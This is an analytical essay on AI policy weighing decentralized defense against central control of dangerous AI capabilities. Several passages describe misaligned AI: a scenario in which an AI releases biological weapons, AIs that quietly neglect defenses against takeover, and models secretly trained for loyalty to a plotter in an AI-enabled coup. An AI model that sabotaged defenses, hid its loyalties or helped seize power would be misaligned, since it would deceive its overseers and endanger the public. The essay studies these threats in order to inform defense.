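# Whether decentralized defense can substitute for central control of dangerous AI capabilities

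## What does decentralized defense claim to replace?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help people do serious harm, for instance by finding software flaws that let intruders in. A society can respond to such a capability by limiting who holds it or by making its use less harmful. For example, a government can limit who holds explosives by requiring a permit to buy them, while a householder can fit a good lock to make burglary harder without having to know who the burglars are. With AI, the choice has become a policy dispute because some people think protection could prevent much, or even all, of the harm that others expect restriction to prevent.

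Central control means that a few authorities decide, through rules or technical measures, who may build, hold or use a dangerous AI capability. Decentralized defense, or hardening, means protection that many separate parties adopt for themselves, as when a hospital patches its software or an office filters its air.

Central control of AI can take several forms. Nonproliferation aims to keep a capability from spreading to more actors by guarding chips, models or access to them. Licensing legally requires people to get permission before they develop, release or use a model. Governments can also control computing power. Training the strongest models takes large numbers of specialized chips, so a government that restricts the sale of those chips can limit who trains such models. The United States does this with export controls.

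Open-weight models are an obstacle to all of these controls. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot take them back, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

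People still disagree about whether governments should limit open-weight releases. In July 2026, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed an open letter defending open weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions by the US government. The signers argue that relying on closed models alone is not inherently safe, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Some signers have a commercial interest in the outcome, but they make only the modest claim that keeping models closed is not enough for safety.

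### Buterin's argument

The best-known political case for hardening comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared technology enthusiasts' hopes but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its magnitude. He called his program d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential", meaning that people should speed up some technologies ahead of others. He sorted the defenses into four fields: physical defense, which includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break; biological defense; cyber defense, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is; and "info defense" against deception, where they often cannot.

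Buterin starts with historical examples. Switzerland leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and has survived among much stronger neighbors, partly because of its mountains. Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, long sheltered peoples who lived outside any state. He contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe. Where defense is hard, Buterin (2025) expects in *d/acc* either a period of war of all against all followed by rule by the strongest, or a ruler who poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. Easy defense also reduces how much a state has to intrude on its own people. For example, a more secure internet gives the police less reason to break into private communications to catch hackers.

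A few landscapes that Buterin picked himself are thin evidence for a general law. Mountains are also an odd model for software patches and air filters, which people have to buy, install and keep up to date. The better argument, which does not depend on Switzerland, is that people who cannot protect themselves have a strong reason to accept a ruler who can.

Buterin next considers who would hold the power to restrict AI. In 2023 he complained that too many plans give a small group extreme and opaque power and then hope for the best. His example was OpenAI, where a few board members dismissed the chief executive on the basis of secret information and declined to explain why until the staff threatened to leave. He also ran nine small polls on social media, and in every one a majority preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone over letting a single company, government or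 international body monopolize it. The respondents were self-selected, and their answer supports hardening less than it might seem to, because someone would have to enforce a ten-year worldwide delay.

By January 2025, Buterin was arguing more sharply that central authorities are often themselves the source of risk. He cited the Covid pandemic, which government-funded experiments on making viruses more dangerous may have started. He added that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air, and that compulsory measures provoked a lasting political backlash. The origin of Covid remains in dispute, and the other two examples show authorities responding badly to a danger, not creating one. His argument about militaries is harder to dismiss. He considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that writes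 safety rules to exempt its own military.

He concludes from this that people should build technology that keeps them safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. His argument gives reasons to want defense to be enough, but it does not show that it is. That depends on what the attacker can do and how much the defenses cost.

### Armor for the sheep

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called AI 2027 with the writer Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI named Consensus-1, whose aims have diverged from those of its makers, releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. That July, Buterin (2025) objected in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario gives the attacker near-magical technology while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

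Buterin tried to estimate the effect of better defenses against an airborne disease. He guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing that lets infected people know to stay home by a factor of 3, and a strengthened immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually put R0 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18, meaning that each infected person infects an average of 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 would bring it to 1 or below, where an outbreak stops growing. But the factors multiply only if the measures work independently of one another and nearly everyone has them. Buterin also said that local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, that Consensus-1 must not be able to hack all their defenses at once, and that it must not dominate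 public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

Buterin generally recommended that defense "armor the sheep" more often, by making targets hard to hurt, and "hunt down all the wolves" less often, by finding and stopping potential attackers. He was arguing against a conclusion people often draw from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that only a dominant power watching everyone could keep a civilization safe once mass destruction becomes easy. Buterin replied that relying on such a power is unworkable in a world that doesn't have one, and that a powerful AI could seize a top-down defense system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. He asked for "a larger share" of defense to consist of armor, which still leaves some role for finding and stopping attackers.

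Kokotajlo (2025), replying on the web forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armor is the better choice wherever both options are available, but wrote that sometimes they are not. He gave the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because dressing the whole population in body armor would not be feasible. He would decide such matters case by case. Buterin had already granted the point in 2023, when he wrote that defensive solutions do not work in all domains and that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear literal body armor.

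The two men largely agree about ordinary threats but disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo thinks the strongest systems at any given time must be trustworthy, though it may be tolerable if weaker ones are not. This is because, in his scenario, a few untrustworthy systems have pulled ahead of every rival, so the defensive inventions would have to come from them. They could advertise a long list of defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover. He fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose.

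Other participants were divided. Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag was tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also proposed checking for sabotage by asking human experts and the AI separately for the fifty most promising defenses, and treating a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that a company that already trusted its AI would act on such a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had not yet read Buterin's essay but attacked the broader hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. This single example bears on whether anyone will build a defense in time, not on whether the defense would work.

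Kokotajlo's objection applies fully only when the attacker is also the main supplier of defenses. A criminal gang or terrorist cell that uses AI tools is not its targets' main supplier, since those targets can buy or download tools too. The case for decentralized defense is therefore stronger against human misuse than against an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

### A case for resilience without d/acc

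The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for hardening on grounds that don't depend on Buterin's politics or forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong aims as speculative. Buterin, by contrast, said in a 2024 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was about 8 or 9 percent.

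Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses against misuse to be downstream, where attacks land: mail filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorized access, and trained staff. They argue that a model may not receive enough information to identify misuse. Suppose a criminal uses AI to trick an employee into giving up a password. The criminal gathers what the employee has posted online, has a model write a persuasive personal email, and then exploits the account that the password opens. If the model receives only the request for the email, it can't distinguish fraud from marketing, because the harm lies in the criminal's plan. A model strict enough to refuse the request would refuse honest customers too.

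They add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so a government bent on nonproliferation would have to enforce it ever more harshly. Relying on nonproliferation would also create a single point of failure. They recommend resilience instead, the capacity of a society to withstand an attack and recover from it. They consider many resilience measures useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favor open model releases and multiple regulators instead of one, but more cautiously, because these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They advise governments to be ready to change course.

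Resilience in their sense includes more than hardening. To defend against biological attack, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment and screen purchases, which requires somebody to decide who may buy. That is a form of control, but they would apply it to laboratory supplies and reject applying it to AI models, where others would put it.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that governments have done little about resilience so far. Resilience requires a legislature, several agencies and many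 private parties to act together, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by decree.

### Three readings of the claim

"Defense can substitute for control" may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one of them can leave another standing.

On the replacement reading, decentralized defense makes central control unnecessary. Governments could let dangerous AI capabilities spread because potential targets would be protected well enough. A single catastrophic threat that no feasible defense could stop would refute this view.

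On the stopgap reading, control holds a capability back temporarily, and defenses take over once the capability spreads. This works only if, for every threat that could be catastrophic, developing and deploying defenses takes no longer than control lasts. The reading also assumes that an adequate defense is possible.

On the case-by-case reading, hardening is enough for some threats, while others need central control for as long as they last. This version is the easiest to defend but the least convenient for anyone who distrusts authority, because someone has to keep control over the remaining threats indefinitely.

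Buterin sometimes writes as if decentralized defense could replace central control, as when he describes safety that does not hand more power to centralized authorities, but his proposals rule that out. In January 2025 he responded to critics who expected human-level AI within about three years and said that accelerating the good would not be enough without slowing the bad. He proposed legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a means of pausing industrial AI hardware worldwide. He called both "temporary stopgaps" because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He likewise considered nuclear nonproliferation a success so far, but not one that could last forever. Six months later he still wanted to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and still favored rules that make AI laboratories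 more transparent. He had also told 80,000 Hours that delaying the most advanced AI only buys time.

So the stopgap reading is his main one, together with the case-by-case concession about body armor. The two are in tension, because if control lapses within about five years and armor does not work in every domain, some threats will end up with neither. In 2023 he gave a partial answer for superintelligence. He argued that people should gradually merge with their computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces, since no humans working with hand-held tools could keep up with such a machine. Merging would not help against a weapon that is cheap to make and hard to armor against unless people went as far as leaving their bodies behind, a possibility he did raise.

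At the end of 2026, Buterin still combined decentralized defense with some central control. He opposed "Plan C", a proposal for safety-minded laboratories to gain a lead over less trusted actors and then press for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his argument that such a race could centralize decisions about advanced AI and deepen mistrust among the institutions competing to control it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes his alternative as open access to models and distributed defenses, combined with cryptographic checks and international oversight, which is a kind of central control even though no single company would hold it.

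Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to proposing that defense replace control of AI models, but they would keep controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment. Scott Alexander, whose essay Buterin was answering, offers a version of the stopgap reading with a much shorter timeline. He estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the closed models are trustworthy, he reasons, they can use those six months to warn people and prepare, and he expects the balance to favor defenders even afterward. Alexander's six months end when someone publishes a comparable model, which may still need a data center to run, whereas Buterin's five years end when the capability fits on a laptop.

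## How long can central control keep a dangerous capability scarce?

Real controls leak, and any plan for hardening looks poor if it is compared with a system of control that never fails. A fair comparison must begin with how long controls can keep a dangerous capability away from attackers. Both the stopgap reading and the case-by-case reading depend on the answer.

### The three pillars of nonproliferation

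*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out an unusually detailed plan for control. The plan aims to stop terrorists and small pariah states from getting AI that could help them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It has three parts, called compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping people from smuggling them. Sellers would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known landmarks, and its built-in code could switch it off if it were in an unauthorized country.

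Information security means protecting model weights from theft and publication. Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to be good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they do not expect it to stop a superpower's spies. They argue that security strong enough to do that would take years to build and would drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American AI companies. They also propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

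AI security to prevent misuse means building safeguards into models and the services that offer them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that a virologist can get help that an anonymous user cannot. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded.

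These measures depend on one another. Safeguards last only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Protecting the weights helps only if every capable developer does it, because a company that guards its model perfectly still achieves little if a competitor gives away one that is just as good. Only control of chips still hinders someone who already has the weights, because they need hardware to run them.

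### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that terrorists will probably try to use AI for attacks and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she doubts that nonproliferation can prevent such an attack for more than a couple of years.

Her argument depends on what a policy tries to restrict. A frontier target is whatever system is most advanced at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making smallpox. Training the most advanced model costs more each year, so fewer organizations can afford it and a government can watch them all. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, as researchers find better training methods and engineers build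 better chips. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for their attack, and that model keeps getting cheaper.

A simple formula shows how long the wait lasts. Let C be what it costs to reach the capability for the first time, B the attacker's budget, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C divided by r to the power t. The attacker can afford it when that equals B, which gives

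t = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a capability first costs $100 million and that an attacker has $10,000. The cost must fall by a factor of 10,000. If it falls fourfold each year, this takes about 6.6 years. If it falls tenfold each year, it takes 4 years. An attacker with $1 million would wait half as long in either case.

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's cost, so even a large increase in cost adds little delay. A government that made the capability ten times as expensive for the attacker would extend the wait by only 1.7 years if the cost falls fourfold each year, and by one year if it falls tenfold.

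Those rates are only illustrations, and recent prices suggest a faster decline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a broad index of ability, at 30 percent of its list price. Fable 5 had come out that June, and a tenfold yearly decline would have lowered the price of roughly the same ability only to about 56 percent of the original after three months. This is a single comparison, and list prices include profit and reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. Still, it suggests that a tenfold yearly decline is not too high an estimate for the cost of use.

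The formula also applies only if attackers must pay to train the model themselves. If a developer publishes an equivalent model, attackers can download it that day instead of waiting for training costs to fall. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about four months. Training costs would have to fall by a factor of a trillion each year to bring a capability from $100 million to $10,000 in that time. How long a capability stays scarce therefore depends mostly on when somebody publishes a model that has it.

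### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, found a similar lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

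For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, lagged by 130 days in early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lagged by 64 days when its weights were published on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, lagged by 175 days when it came out on December 1. Lags of two to six months have been normal for more than two years, while both open and closed models improved enormously.

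The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions or close imitations of them, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar task, including an attack. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag he measures can leave out months when a capability existed only inside a laboratory.

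Even ten months is far less than the five years Buterin expects between a supercomputer and a laptop, or the time the formula gives for a poor attacker at either illustrative rate.

A lag in general ability is not a direct measure of the lag in dangerous ability, but a small budget is already enough for some dangerous work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of these fixes before every user has received the update. An attacker with $10,000 could afford several attacks of this kind. Finding an unknown flaw is harder than working backward from a published fix, so the result does not show that $1,000 is enough for every kind of hacking.

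### Can governments make the lag longer?

One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. The imitator pays mainly for those answers, not for the research behind the stronger model. In a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, Reuters found increasingly sophisticated use of distillation (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

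Distillation weakens chip controls, because a company that trains on the answers of a rival's model needs less computing. But it requires access to that model, and the rival can cut off suspicious accounts. This seems to be having an effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a very large model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The obstacle also gave Z.AI a reason to make another model more efficient. That same month, it instead released a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models about three or four times the size.

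The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have found ways around the restrictions. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Companies could also get computing power without smuggling, if a data center in another country imported the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The New York Times reported, according to the Business Times, that one operator ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

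On November 19, 2026, an American rule closed much of this second route. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and linked data centers count as one. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears that chips may be diverted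 from those countries, but it exempts many American buyers there.

The rule is too new to have changed the measured lag, but there are forecasts. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the time between its major releases could double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months in its headline. People close to the affected companies may have reason to overstate the damage. Still, anti-distillation measures and chip controls together could plausibly lengthen a three-month lag to six or nine months.

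Pressure on China alone cannot add much more than that. Amazon published Ergo about six months after a closed model had reached the same level, and restrictions on Chinese companies do not stop Amazon from publishing its next model. The United States would have to restrict its own companies' releases to lengthen the lag further. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

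### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes how Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used to train it further, while keeping general programming.

Moonshot then tested the model on finding and exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks, up from 33.3 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A similar version that Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The cuts removed less than 10 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. This result would be expected if hacking relies mostly on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons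 to keep.

Other developers can undo the benefit. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker could use that model instead. People who download Kimi can also train it further on hacking material, at far less cost than training such a model from scratch.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target, because it compares Moonshot's model with the best systems that exist. As those systems improve, Moonshot can publish more dangerous models and still meet its standard. A hospital with old software is equally vulnerable to a given model whether that model ranks first or third in the world at hacking.

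### What the law licenses

At the end of 2026, American law requires a license to export many advanced chips, but none of the main AI measures requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Two of those measures take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | Six companies will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |
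| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

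The Accord's commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and Reuters reported its deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the three state laws. New York has opened a register of large developers so that the state knows whom it is supervising, though the register looks a little like licensing. Fines there reach $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

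These measures can still affect what companies do. A developer that has publicly promised to test whether its models can help with biological weapons will find it harder to skip the test, and an auditor may notice if it does. But a developer can meet all these duties and still publish its models' weights. The laws help the public and officials learn more about dangerous capabilities, but they don't keep those capabilities scarce.

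Federal export law has moved away from controlling model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export-control category for certain model weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule containing that category, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 chip rule formally deleted the category. The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June 2026 with an order against two Anthropic models.

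China has proposed broader controls. An October 2026 draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. But it would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Even Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want licenses for chips, do not ask for licenses for models. They argue that good practice in AI safeguards changes every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their models to cause serious harm. Liability gives a large company a strong reason to be careful, but it has less effect on a foreign company beyond the reach of the courts or a company too small to pay for a catastrophe.

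### Are chips like uranium?

Hendrycks and his co-authors model their plan on nuclear nonproliferation, which has a good record. Eighty-one years after the first atomic bombs, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group does. AI is similar in some respects. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that take great skill and expensive equipment to make, so governments can count and inspect them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

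That correlation supports controlling chips to limit who can build the strongest models, but the computing needed for a given level of ability can still fall. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective. Unlike nuclear technology, AI has developed this way. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

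The other major difference is that model weights can be copied, while enriched uranium can't. A country that gives away its uranium no longer has it, and the recipient has only as much as it received. Once a company publishes a model's weights, a million people can each have the whole model. A country that breaks a nuclear agreement adds one nuclear power, which other countries can identify and try to deter, whereas a single breach of an agreement on weights can give the capability to people nobody can identify.

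Nuclear diplomacy offers a better precedent for central control. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while pointing thousands of them at each other, and after the Soviet collapse the United States paid to help secure Russian nuclear material. Each government acted out of self-interest, since neither would gain if terrorists got a bomb. The leading open-weight model is now Chinese, so an agreement with China on what nobody should publish would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than any American law could alone. China's draft controls and Moonshot's own cuts suggest that at least some people in China also worry about cyberattacks.

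### The best case for control

Even if Toner is right about costs, supporters of control still have a strong argument. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers. So a chip licensing system has to supervise far fewer parties than a program to harden every hospital, water company and school. Licensing can also start quickly, because the agencies that administer export controls already exist.

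Computing power also limits what an attacker can do with a published model. Kimi K3 and its successor each have nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory if an attacker compresses each parameter to half a byte. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so either model needs at least six chips, and servers usually come with eight. Renting one B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. An eight-chip server would therefore cost about $1,400 a day, and the attacker with $10,000 could rent one for a week.

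Someone who wants help with a single plan, such as how to grow a pathogen, may need only a week of computing time, so chip controls offer little protection against that person. The American rule on remote access has a threshold of about 760 H100 chips and is not designed to catch such a small user. But someone who wants to attack thousands of companies at once might need a thousand servers, at about $1.4 million a day, and would find it much harder to hide the purchase or rental. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of an attack long after they have stopped keeping the capability scarce. This protection weakens as smaller models become able to do the same work.

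A delay removes a larger share of society's exposure when the defense is faster to build. Suppose defenders start work when a capability first appears and need D months to finish, while control keeps the capability from attackers for L months. Society is then exposed for D minus L months, or not at all if L is at least D. If the defense is a software overhaul that takes six months, a four-month delay cuts the exposure from six months to two, which prevents two-thirds of the attacks if attackers would have struck at a steady rate. If the defense means replacing the ventilation in a country's public buildings over five years, the same delay cuts the exposure only from 60 months to 56.

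Hendrycks and his co-authors defend their nonproliferation plan partly on the grounds that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use." Toner reads them as wanting to hold dangerous capabilities back indefinitely, but on this point their view is close to hers. She welcomes the current practice of keeping the newest models private for some months, and wants defenders to use that time, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

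Control is most promising where the danger comes from the most advanced systems themselves. Toner limits her argument to human misuse, not AI that escapes its makers' control. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the threat comes from the few companies that own such clusters, and a government can find them.

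## What happens when the central controller fails?

A government that can find the few companies with the largest computing clusters can stop them from doing something reckless. It can also misjudge what they have built, or use its power over them for purposes unrelated to safety. If everyone relies on central control, a failure of that control defeats the whole system.

Central control can fail in four ways. Outsiders may steal what the controller guards. A faction with no right to be in charge may take over the controller. The people rightfully in charge may use their power for something it was not meant for, or they may make an honest mistake. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse, so it matters which ones are likely.

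### Theft

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, found a flaw in Microsoft's Windows that let an intruder take over a computer over a network. It built a hacking tool, later known as EternalBlue, to exploit the flaw. It did not tell Microsoft for more than five years, because a fix would have made the tool useless. After a group called the Shadow Brokers stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017. The group published the tool a month later.

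On May 12, a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 machines in about 150 countries. NotPetya, which the British and American governments attributed to Russia, began spreading on June 27, partly by the same means. One victim, the shipping company Maersk, said it had to spend up to $300 million replacing computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because stolen software, unlike a missile, can be reused and copied without limit.

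But the case supports decentralized defense less clearly than it may seem to. Microsoft released the fix 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) explains that the update protected newer Windows systems that installed it automatically, but many other computers still lacked it. After a central holder failed to guard a dangerous tool, many separate owners didn't install a free defense in time.

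To keep its tool working, the NSA also had to leave everyone's computers vulnerable, including those of American hospitals and companies. Control of AI need not have this drawback, because a developer can give defenders access to a powerful model while withholding it from everyone else.

Model weights are an attractive target because they contain the result of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. A compressed copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, which identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and level 5 can withstand a state that has made the company a top target. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading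 laboratories were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the admission by Hendrycks and his co-authors that their plan would not stop a superpower's spies.

Intruders can also gain access to a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave access only to selected organizations. Members of a private chat group reportedly got in that same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company. The group apparently launched no attacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized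 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of damage to its core systems. A developer that discovers such an intruder can shut off access, which it can't do once somebody has copied the weights.

### Capture by a faction

In August 1991, the Soviet vice president, defense minister, secret police chief and other officials tried to seize power. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. For about three days, their faction controlled one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. The coup collapsed partly because soldiers, including an elite secret police unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

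Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this last obstacle. Nobody can seize a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. But if AI systems could do most of this work, a plotter who controlled them would need fewer people's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to get such control. A head of state or a general could openly commission AI systems that obey the person at the top, even when an order is illegal. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If testers missed the hidden loyalty, the model could spread through the armed forces and the civil service and pass the loyalty on to later models it helped train. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves,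 giving them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match. Because AI can speed up AI research, a small lead might grow into a very large one before rivals or the public noticed.

The argument depends on large assumptions. AI systems would have to replace soldiers as well as analysts, and armed forces would have to deploy them before anyone had properly tested them for hidden loyalties. If a system's loyalty were open, people who could see its purpose would have to approve it. No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the Soviet case shows only how much the old obstacle mattered. But the assumptions become easier to satisfy as AI improves, and a successful coup could be permanent, whereas a company whose model is stolen can still build another.

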